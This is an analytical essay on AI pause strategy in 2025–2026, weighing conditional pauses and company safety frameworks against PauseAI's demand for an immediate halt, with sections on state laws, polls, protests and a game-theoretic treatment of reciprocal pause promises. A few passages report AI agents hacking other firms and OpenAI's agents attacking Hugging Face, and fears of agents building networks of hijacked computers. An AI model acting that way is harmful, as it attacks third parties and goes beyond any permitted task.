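RSPs became a basis for law, so the claim that they replaced law is wrong as it stands. By his own test, Christiano had no reason to withdraw his support. But METR was too optimistic about the standards. The two American laws mostly require developers to follow their own frameworks, and attempts in both states to ban releasing unreasonably dangerous models failed.

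A commenter on Christiano's post had warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants. The commenter thought companies would invent a risk framework that ignored established practice and then lobby governments to enforce it. SB 53 partly fits this description, since a company gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does. But RSPs may not be the reason the law is mild. Governors who feared driving the industry away would have wanted a mild law anyway, and without the companies' policies to copy, they might have signed nothing. There is little sign that either state would have passed a moratorium instead.

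### Can any of these laws order a halt?

None of the laws now on the books expressly allows an official to stop a training run. California's vetoed bill came closest.

| Law | Basis in company policy | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol | The attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to stop a dangerous activity |
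| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers must publish and follow a safety framework | No express power; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | No express power; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories agree to continue only if they find the risk acceptable | The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw it, but has no express power over training |

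The European power could matter a great deal to a company that needs European customers, but it would do little about a model that an American developer trained in the United States and used only internally. Such a model might be the most dangerous kind if it was speeding up AI research.

The American laws could enforce a pause indirectly. If a developer's published framework said that it would stop training at a certain threshold, California could fine it for continuing. But the fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. A developer could also leave the promise out, or change its framework before continuing, since SB 53 only requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

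## Is the demand for an immediate pause unwinnable?

The new laws are weak, but people who favour triggers say that demanding an immediate halt would have produced nothing, because no government will agree to one. Some obstacles, such as distrust between Washington and Beijing, would hinder either kind of pause. The objection therefore counts against PauseAI's demand in particular only if leaving out the trigger makes a pause harder to get.

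### The case against asking for it

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger argued that companies and governments give up value they might have in the future much more readily than value they already have. The strictest parts of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) apply only to models that nobody has built yet, so a company can adopt the policy without losing much today, while an immediate halt would cause losses from the first day.

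Hubinger also thought that an immediate halt offers no early victories. He thought it was a mistake to save political influence for the vote that matters most, as many people try to do. American presidents who get their way in Congress tend to get it again, become more popular, and strengthen their party in the long run. By the same logic, campaigners should win something small, such as a company's first incomplete promise, and use the reputation they gain to ask for more.

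A pause with a trigger also draws less opposition, because even people who never expect the trigger to be met can accept it. The anonymous laboratory researcher in the September 2023 debate similarly thought that most people can agree nobody should build a very dangerous system, and that opposition falls as the condition for stopping becomes less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm.

The researcher doubted that campaigners could get an unconditional pause, but was not very confident of this and said that it was not decisive. Even if both kinds of pause were available, the researcher would choose the conditional one, for the timing reasons discussed earlier. Hubinger's position depends much more on the politics. He told one critic that the real trade-off was the probability of success, and that he would campaign for a six-month pause if he thought it would reduce the risk more. Evidence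 that an immediate pause was winnable ought therefore to change Hubinger's position, but it would have little effect on the researcher's.

Hubinger's point about present and future value explains why companies sign conditional promises, but it doesn't show that they will keep them. By the time a model reaches the trigger, the future value has become present value, and the company faces the sacrifice it avoided by signing early. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause when keeping it began to look like a large sacrifice. A law passed early would work better because it would still bind the company after the sacrifice had grown.

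The two demands are also closer in cost than he suggests. PauseAI would leave existing models in use, so companies could go on selling them. Joseph Miller, the director of Pause AI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." The value of that next generation also lies in the future, but companies have already borrowed, hired and built data centres to develop it, so they would feel much of the loss at once.

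The argument about early victories has been partially tested. Supporters of RSPs got their first wins when other companies adopted similar policies and some lawmakers built on them. Under Hubinger's theory, later wins should have been easier. But attempts to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models failed in two American states, and the company with the most explicit promise weakened it. Three years may be too short to test the theory, and a president with a party in Congress is a poor model for a campaign group anyway.

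### PauseAI's replies

PauseAI's fullest answer is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 essay by da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the group's chief executive. The essay is also an appeal for money, so its account of PauseAI's achievements deserves some caution.

Their first reply is that people cannot organise around "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options", and that a movement needs one clear demand its members can defend. The anonymous researcher partly agreed, guessing that a campaigner gets about five words of the public's attention, which is too few to explain a conditional pause. Fournes adds that a precise demand makes a movement harder to capture. A company that is training a larger model can persuade people that it is scaling responsibly, but it can hardly convince them that it has paused.

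PauseAI is more flexible in practice than this suggests. da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. PauseAI's German chapter issued a statement, signed by 152 professors, urging the government to back "red lines" for AI, which are closer to triggers than to an immediate halt. Fournes is also content to let policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI decide how to present the case to politicians. The demand that attracts volunteers therefore need not be the text that a parliament votes on, and Hubinger's objection is mostly about that text.

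They also argue that the belief that nobody can stop the race is one of the main reasons nobody tries. A politician who is alone in supporting a pause looks foolish if it goes wrong, whereas one of fifty can share the blame. Suppose that 100 legislators privately want a pause. The first will say so even if nobody else has, the second will speak once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the second legislator instead waits for two colleagues, only the first will ever speak, even though all 100 still want a pause.

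This can happen, and it is a good reason not to treat silence as opposition. But it applies equally to a conditional pause, which timid legislators would find easier to endorse. It also explains only the resistance that comes from doubting a pause is possible. A company that makes billions from each new model has a reason to resist a halt even if it is sure a halt is possible.

The most persuasive part of the essay is about incentives. Da Rui and Fournes describe a politician who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because none of her voters has ever raised the subject. They say they met a real case at their Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to organise voters who worry about catastrophe. It argues that they would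 help any serious safety policy, so organising them would be worthwhile even if a pause never came.

That is a sensible defence of the organisation, but it concedes some of the argument. If PauseAI's real aim is to build a body of worried voters, it has to show that "pause now" recruits them better than another short slogan, such as "don't build dangerous AI". The essay doesn't make that comparison.

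One reader of the essay questioned whether politicians need the voters at all, since the American government had recently banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign for it. Fournes answered that such a ban reflects whatever the administration cares about that month, and that the next executive can undo it overnight if no organised public defends it. He accepted that claiming policymakers never act without public pressure would be too strong.

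The anonymous researcher had the opposite worry, that public pressure would make matters worse. Politicians might adopt measures that look good but do little, much as some have banned plastic straws, or the subject might become so controversial that they could no longer agree on anything. The second fear has not come true so far, at least among voters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that concern about the speed of AI crosses party lines, and that few Americans think either party has an advantage in dealing with it.

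### What pollsters asked

Campaigners for an immediate halt often cite polls. Recent polls show that Americans want AI development to slow down, but they provide much less evidence about which kind of pause people want.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days, ending on 20 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the margin of error as 3 percentage points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that a majority of all respondents, 55 per cent, said slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing and 32 per cent were unsure or gave no answer.

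A few weeks later, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September poll, describes the public as wanting to slow development but not stop it. This is weaker evidence against PauseAI than it appears, because a halt to frontier training would stop the development of larger models but leave existing chatbots running, and a respondent could reasonably call that either slowing or stopping.

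A survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, used wording closer to that of an actual demand. About 64 per cent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it has been proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for this position, and the figure combines people who want a conditional ban with people who want a permanent one.

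| Survey | What respondents judged | Result | Which demand it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | Any slowdown, with or without a trigger |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether it matters more to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of other countries | 73% safely, 23% ahead | Almost any safety policy, including an RSP |
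| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly | None in particular |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or never be built | 64% agreed with one or the other | A halt with a strict release condition, or a ban |

Someone who wants training to stop today and someone who would pause only if a test showed danger could give the same answer to every one of these questions. The polls therefore can't show that the unconditional demand is more popular, as its supporters sometimes imply, or less popular, as the researcher expected.

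A pollster could test fairly cheaply whether the wording changes support by giving each respondent one of three versions at random: pause now, pause until developers prove that the next systems are safe, or pause if tests show that a system is dangerous. If support was near 50 per cent, the pollster would need about 1,600 people for each version for a four in five chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The total of roughly 4,700 people is more than three times as many as Reuters and Ipsos surveyed.

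### How much voters care

Somebody who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may still vote entirely on prices or health care. Politicians know this, and respond much more to people whose votes depend on an issue.

The AP-NORC poll measures only a small part of this. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many want it to protect workers, about half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer say it about competing with China. A politician can learn from these results which goals people want AI policy to serve, but not how AI compares with everything else the government does. The poll is also a bad sign for campaigners, because a voter who cares a lot about AI has no obvious way to vote on it. Although 67 per cent disapprove of Donald Trump's handling of AI,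 few people think that either party would do better.

In the discussion under PauseAI's essay, a volunteer in Australia wrote that he knew of surveys in which four-fifths of Australians were concerned about AI's harms. But at his first meeting with a politician's office, the staff told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He found this implausible at the time, but later concluded that being concerned about an issue is very different from writing to a politician about it.

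Attention to the subject jumped in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, trace the surge to 9 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. The heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news of those calls. But attention can fade within weeks, and some of the political interest in AI has little to do with extinction. The Straits Times, for example, mentions people living near data centres who were angry about the noise and put pressure on politicians before the November elections.

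PauseAI had been making much the same demand for three years when this happened. The wording hardly changed in September 2026, yet Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. A warning from inside a leading company and news of AI agents hacking other firms evidently won the demand more support than improving its form could have. This fits da Rui and Fournes's claim that a single event can briefly make the impossible possible, provided a movement already exists to take advantage of it.

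### Does a radical demand help moderate ones?

An unwinnable demand might still help by making weaker demands look reasonable, which is known as the radical flank effect. The anonymous researcher accepted that a "bad cop" could build public pressure for a crude policy while a "good cop" used that pressure to get a better one, but doubted that this would work for something as complicated as AI alignment.

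da Rui and Fournes mention the effect but do not claim it for PauseAI. They borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, in which a movement needs citizens who understand the problem, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. They describe PauseAI as the organiser and leave it to "radical activists" to widen the range of opinions that people consider acceptable. Their own marches are supposed to look mainstream and show how many people care.

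Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group used radical methods and whether it had radical aims.

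Radical methods, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderate group. It looked less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

That result weakens the usual defence of PauseAI's demand. PauseAI has an ambitious aim but uses peaceful methods, and refuses to work with groups that it expects to encourage violence. If people react to AI campaigns as they did to these two movements, asking for an immediate halt will not make an RSP or a conditional treaty look more moderate, but a group that broke the law could make PauseAI look moderate. It is uncertain whether Stop AI would have this effect, because its blockades are much milder than destroying property.

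The evidence is limited because participants read short descriptions and gave their opinions straight afterwards, whereas a real campaign lasts for years. Simpson and his colleagues also measured support among ordinary people, and a minister looking for a compromise may react differently. But anyone who justifies the unconditional demand by its effect on weaker ones now needs evidence of that effect.

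### The London marches

Only Miller and one other campaigner attended Pause AI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. A PauseAI protest in Britain in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. In February 2026, a march went past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the day. PauseAI calls it the largest AI safety protest to that point, though London often sees marches hundreds of times that size.

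The marchers' official demand was that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause. Their own reasons for marching varied. Transformer's reporter met illustrators angry that AI companies had copied their work, and many people worried about data centres and water. One musician suggested licensing legitimate uses of AI instead of banning it outright. Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, which was to "slow down".

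In PauseAI's essay, da Rui and Fournes write that at an assembly after the march, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If true, this would be good evidence that the demand unites people. But one participant replied that the organisers had settled on the demand beforehand, and that people at the assembly sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries. The participant did not think anyone had changed their mind.

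Pull the Plug's next move supports the participant's view. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to another London march on 5 December and asks for regulation and democratic oversight of AI, but does not mention a pause. Apparently, a slogan can unite a coalition for one march without becoming its members' main demand.

On 21 November, Pause AI UK held its own march from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds" of people, whose placards included "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). Yeni Şafak quotes a 60-year-old marcher who said "we need to pause now" and also asked for international regulation and collaboration.

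"Hundreds" is too vague to show whether the movement had grown since February, but it does show that few of the September recruits were ready to march. If at least 20,000 people had signed up and fewer than 1,000 marched, fewer than one in 20 of the recruits can have been there. This is normal, since marching takes far more time than signing a petition, but a politician has to look at turnout to see how much people care.

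Money and reputation may limit the movement more than its demand does. A reader of PauseAI's essay, who thought the group well worth funding, noted that the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. The reader suspected that people agreed with a pause but did not want to be associated with the group. Fournes blamed a lack of reach, saying that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024, while PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. The two statements asked for much the same thing, so either explanation would weaken the claim that the demand itself is the obstacle.

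### How governments have responded

Trump has refused to slow AI down at all. In late September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His reason, according to Ortutay and Sanders, is that China would gain an advantage.

Trump also declined to support Dario Amodei's proposal for a voluntary slowdown, which was far milder than PauseAI's demand. Trump's objection to an immediate halt would apply equally to a conditional one on the day a model reached the trigger, unless China had to stop as well. He might find it easier to accept a condition today if it lay far enough in the future, but only because he could expect a later president to deal with it.

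The British government has been more polite. On 15 September, while Pause AI UK campaigners protested at the gates of Downing Street, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, spoke to trade unionists in Brighton. Foot quotes her as saying that the government should "heed the warnings" of people who develop AI and was "ready to work with international partners". She spoke of guard-rails but did not offer a pause. Britain has not passed a law with a capability trigger either.

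Conditional demands have had more success elsewhere, but mostly in getting written into policies and laws. In California and New York, the laws that grew out of company policies passed only without a ban on releasing dangerous models. The researcher was therefore right that a weaker condition provokes less opposition, but the opposition seems to return as soon as a condition might stop a developer. No government has yet halted frontier training under either kind of demand, and the lack of a trigger condition explains little of PauseAI's failure to win a pause.

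PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. Eight members attended, and Stuart Russell gave the main speech. According to da Rui and Fournes, the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice towards restrictions on developing models beyond certain capability thresholds. Benifei, though sympathetic, was suggesting a conditional halt rather than the immediate one PauseAI had asked for.

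This is a single case, which PauseAI reported itself, and Russell's speech may have mattered more than any slogan. Either camp could still cite it as support. Hubinger could say that lawmakers choose a trigger when they want to act, and PauseAI could say that nobody in that room would have discussed a trigger if it had not asked for more. The suggestion would also amend a weak code, which companies are free not to sign.

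## Can a promise to pause if others pause bring the two camps together?

AI companies often say that they can't pause alone. In 2025 a few campaigners responded by asking for a promise that would bind a company only if its rivals stopped too. Stop the AI Race now asks the chief executive of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same.

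People who want training to stop today and people who would wait for a test result can both support a promise to pause if others pause, because they don't have to agree on how dangerous today's models are. They can leave open when the pause should start, which is the question that divides them.

### From a hunger strike to the San Francisco marches

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, also went on hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind's office in London, but asked for less. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi said he was not trying to make Hassabis a villain. One critic replied that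 a hunger strike was a poor choice for someone with that aim, because it makes anyone who refuses the demand look like a villain.

In January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). When Stop the AI Race (2026) announced its first march, it added that he saw international coordination as one of the main obstacles. His answer differed little from his earlier position. He had refused to sign the 2023 open letter because, he later explained, a pause is no use unless the whole world joins, including China, and somebody monitors it. He also feared the overhang of better chips that a long pause would leave.

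The organisers concluded that "public pressure works" and took the demand to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They thought Amodei already partly agreed. In the first announcement, they wrote that he had told an audience at Davos he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. In a later version, Stop the AI Race wrote only that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. That is a much smaller offer, because others are also in the race. The later version also cites OpenAI's charter as a commitment to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to human-level AI. The charter limits this to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and OpenAI would decide which rivals qualify.

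The movement remained small through its first two marches. The first went past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March, a month after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, had expected about 140 people. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens", the organisers' event page lists 189 attendees, and Trazzi later claimed nearly 200, which he called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. He expected about 200 for the second march, on 11 July. Financial Express put that crowd at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, put it at just over 200.

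It was broad for its size, though. Nate Soares of MIRI and David Krueger of the campaign group Evitable spoke in March, and people from PauseAI took part. Thirteen groups joined in July. Trazzi quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the AI safety world and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres. Stop AI is not among the partners Trazzi named for March. Its demand for a permanent ban would fit badly with a promise to pause only if others do.

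### When would the promise be enough?

The answer depends on what each laboratory wants most. Suppose there are only two laboratories, A and B, and each outcome has a score for how much each laboratory likes it. A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A knows B will pause, it prefers to pause too, since pausing gives it 4 and racing gives it 3. If it expects B to race, it prefers to race, since racing gives it 2 and pausing gives it 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two laboratories that would both rather stop can go on racing for years because neither is sure the other will stop.

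If A puts the chance that B will pause at p, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better when p is above two-thirds. A public promise from B could raise A's confidence above two-thirds, and B would have no reason to break it as long as A paused too. This is harder with more laboratories. If there are five, and a single holdout would ruin the pause as completely as B would, A must be more than two-thirds sure that all four of the others will pause. If they decide independently, A must be about 90 per cent sure of each one.

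If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a laboratory expects the winner to dominate the world economy, then racing is better whatever the other laboratory does. Each laboratory would sign the promise and then break it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the companies' position in July.

Inspections and penalties can solve this. If inspectors catch a cheat half the time and impose a penalty of 4 points, cheating scores only 3 on average, and the laboratories are back in the situation shown in the first table. Quick detection might work even without a penalty. Suppose the scores are monthly and the laboratories agree to pause for a year. A laboratory that keeps its word gets 48. One that cheats from the start gets 5 a month until its rival finds out and resumes racing, and 2 a month after that. It scores higher by cheating only if it can keep the secret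 for more than eight months.

Large data centres are hard to hide for that long. But the calculation assumes that a secret lead of a few months has no lasting value, and anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development will doubt that. The calculation also fails near the end of a pause with a fixed end date, when the rival has too little time left to retaliate. The pause button described earlier would help with inspections.

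Nobody can work out the real scores from what chief executives say, because an executive who would cheat has every reason to claim otherwise. The scores also probably differ between companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a frontier dominated by OpenAI and Anthropic. If every laboratory had to stop at its own best model, those two would keep their lead throughout the pause, and the others would have little reason to join. If laboratories could keep training until they matched the best existing model, the leaders would lose their advantage. A real agreement would have to specify which rule applies, which the demand doesn't do.

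### A promise that may cost nothing

Taken literally, the promise might never start a pause. If A promises to stop when B stops, and B promises to stop when A stops, both can keep racing without breaking their word. The organisers partly address this by defining the commitment as one that independent auditors would check, and Trazzi has said that once everyone agrees to the conditional pause, "we can enforce this", according to exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026).

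A promise to pause if others pause would still need a start date. Each laboratory could agree, for example, to stop on 1 March if all the others had signed the same promise by then. The two camps would probably argue about the date, because people who favour triggers would want a test result to determine it.

Trazzi's critic in 2025 objected that the major companies were extremely unlikely to all agree to stop unless the US government told them to. He thought a promise from DeepMind would therefore show where the company stood but commit it to nothing, and he suggested asking the companies to ask the government to stop everyone. Another reader saw an advantage in how little the promise would require. DeepMind could safely agree because it expected the others to refuse, and the campaign would get the publicity.

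A conditional promise becomes more demanding, however, as more companies sign. The first company to sign gives up almost nothing, because so many others have yet to join. The last signature starts the pause, so that company gives up as much as it would under an unconditional promise. A chief executive who signs early without meaning it is betting that another company will refuse, and each new signature makes that a worse bet. Trazzi also insists on a real commitment, and points out that a chief executive who merely "expects" to do something has not committed to it.

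He has a weaker answer to the problem that a single refusal releases everyone from the promise. Musk's refusal could release Altman and Amodei, and since the July march also asked for China to stop, one Chinese company's refusal could release all the Americans. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect before everybody has joined. The Paris climate agreement came into force after at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of emissions had ratified it. Laboratories could promise to stop once the owners of 90 per cent of the world's AI chips had signed, though they would risk somebody using the remaining tenth to catch up.

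Some marchers are drawn to the demand because the companies could agree to it. Sloan writes that he joined the march because it had a clear objective that the companies could conceivably meet, and that he would not have joined one against AI in general.

The demand fits poorly with the case for an unconditional pause. If every developer has a duty to stop whatever the others do, as Holly Elmore believes, a chief executive who promises to stop once everyone else does is offering as a concession what he is already obliged to do. PauseAI would prefer a treaty, because it does not expect any company to pause alone. Its supporters marched anyway, which makes sense if they see the promise as a step towards a treaty. A company that has publicly agreed to stop alongside its rivals will find it harder to lobby against a law that makes them all stop.

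### Three texts for both camps

People who disagree about what should trigger a pause have also found some common ground in writing. The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay in September.

| Text | What would start | When | Who would decide | What would end it |
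|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence | At once | Not stated | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown | Now for the tools; no date for the slowdown | The US government and its international partners would build the tools; not stated who would use them | Not stated |
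| Amodei's essay | Slower improvement in AI capabilities, without a halt to training | At once, in three steps | Companies first, then governments, eventually including authoritarian ones | Not stated; Amodei hopes to gain a year or two |

The statement is the strictest of the three. A ban on superintelligence need not affect today's training runs, so a supporter of triggers can sign it without giving up the next generation of models. A supporter of an immediate pause gets a condition for lifting the ban that is as demanding as PauseAI's.

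The employees' letter asks only for the tools to make a later slowdown possible. Its signatories believe AI companies may be close to automating their own research and society may need "the option to buy time". According to Reuters, they worked at Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, Zvi Mowshowitz gives an estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff.

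Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had already taken a similar position in June, when Altman and his chief scientist called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed".

The loose wording helped people with different views sign, much as it had in March 2023. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because he thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but said "I'm not in favor of stopping". Mowshowitz thinks the loose wording was the right choice. He argues that people can support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it is time for one, and that governments that wait for the emergency will have no good tools when it comes.

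Critics doubted the signatories' sincerity. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "They could just stop". Others suspected the large companies of wanting rules to keep out smaller rivals. Sinofsky's remark is a fair reply to a chief executive, and the halts of 2026 showed that a company can stop some work alone for a few weeks. It is less fair to an employee, who can't stop a company by signing or resigning.

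Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* than the letter he had signed. He wanted progress to slow down now, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

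His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

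The evaluators would do the most to make a reciprocal promise work, because they would give each company some evidence of what its rivals were doing. But none of the steps is the promise the marchers wanted. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and he did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. He supported further restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Those restrictions give Beijing a reason to see a joint slowdown as a way to keep China behind.

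### How PauseAI and MIRI responded

In a clause-by-clause response to the employees' letter, Soares welcomed it as progress but thought it played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He also doubted that better security or oversight could contain machines that were rapidly improving themselves.

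He would have preferred the signatories to write that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with this wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He was probably right, given what viemccoy wrote, so support for the letter can't be counted as support for a halt.

MIRI has nevertheless produced research that could help build the tools. Among other things, it found that other people can exactly reproduce the numbers inside a running model if its operator reports enough about how it ran. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a company's computations to check that its chips had been doing what the company claimed. A conditional pause and an immediate one would both need such checks.

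PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, takes a similar view of practical cooperation. In a discussion of the group's strategy, he listed verification methods and "the capacity to pause" among the policies that an organised public would help to achieve. He also said that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. A shared text can help because they can sign it without joining anyone's campaign.

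PauseAI did not reduce its demands after the events of September. In a post that month, *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes urged everyone in AI safety to spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, Britain to convene a summit to prepare one, and other governments to act within their own borders and put pressure on Washington. Amodei had just shifted what counted as an acceptable position closer to PauseAI's, and Fournes used that shift to press for the whole demand. This fits his view that a movement needs one clear request, but it also shows that he and Amodei had agreed on little beyond the need to slow down.

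### From September to December

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman and Musk supported Amodei without endorsing his full plan. Altman promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Alberto reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The companies' leaders had moved some way towards a joint slowdown, but the two governments that would have to enforce it had not.

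Stop the AI Race responded by changing its demand. On 17 September, it marched to San Francisco's City Hall and asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency. Trazzi wanted the city to enforce a pause on frontier development within its limits. This would have stopped OpenAI and Anthropic while Google DeepMind carried on in London, contrary to the group's founding idea that nobody should have to stop alone. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that the organisers also called for a global treaty and that the crowd numbered only dozens.

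On 20 October the group was a partner in the "Freeze AI Now" walkout. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the rally outside OpenAI as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new rules from Congress. Reciprocity was evidently not a matter of principle for the group's campaigners, who had asked for it when the companies seemed most likely to act and dropped it when they turned to governments, which can stop several companies at once.

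In November, Amodei (2026) also proposed principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and described what Anthropic was already doing to follow them. He argued that the risks depend on how people build AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A law requiring this would be a conditional pause, and unlike Anthropic's own policy, it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

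Mowshowitz replied on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepted that careful work can make AI safer, but doubted that it could make superintelligence safe enough. He also attacked Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which the company competes at the frontier and tries to get its rivals to copy its safety practices. He argued that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it to set a good example.

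He also noticed that, by Amodei's account, a company can set such an example while in second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less by stopping first than it has claimed. In the first payoff table, raising the lone pauser's score from 0 to 1 lowers how confident a company must be that its rival will also pause, for pausing to be worthwhile, from two-thirds to a half.
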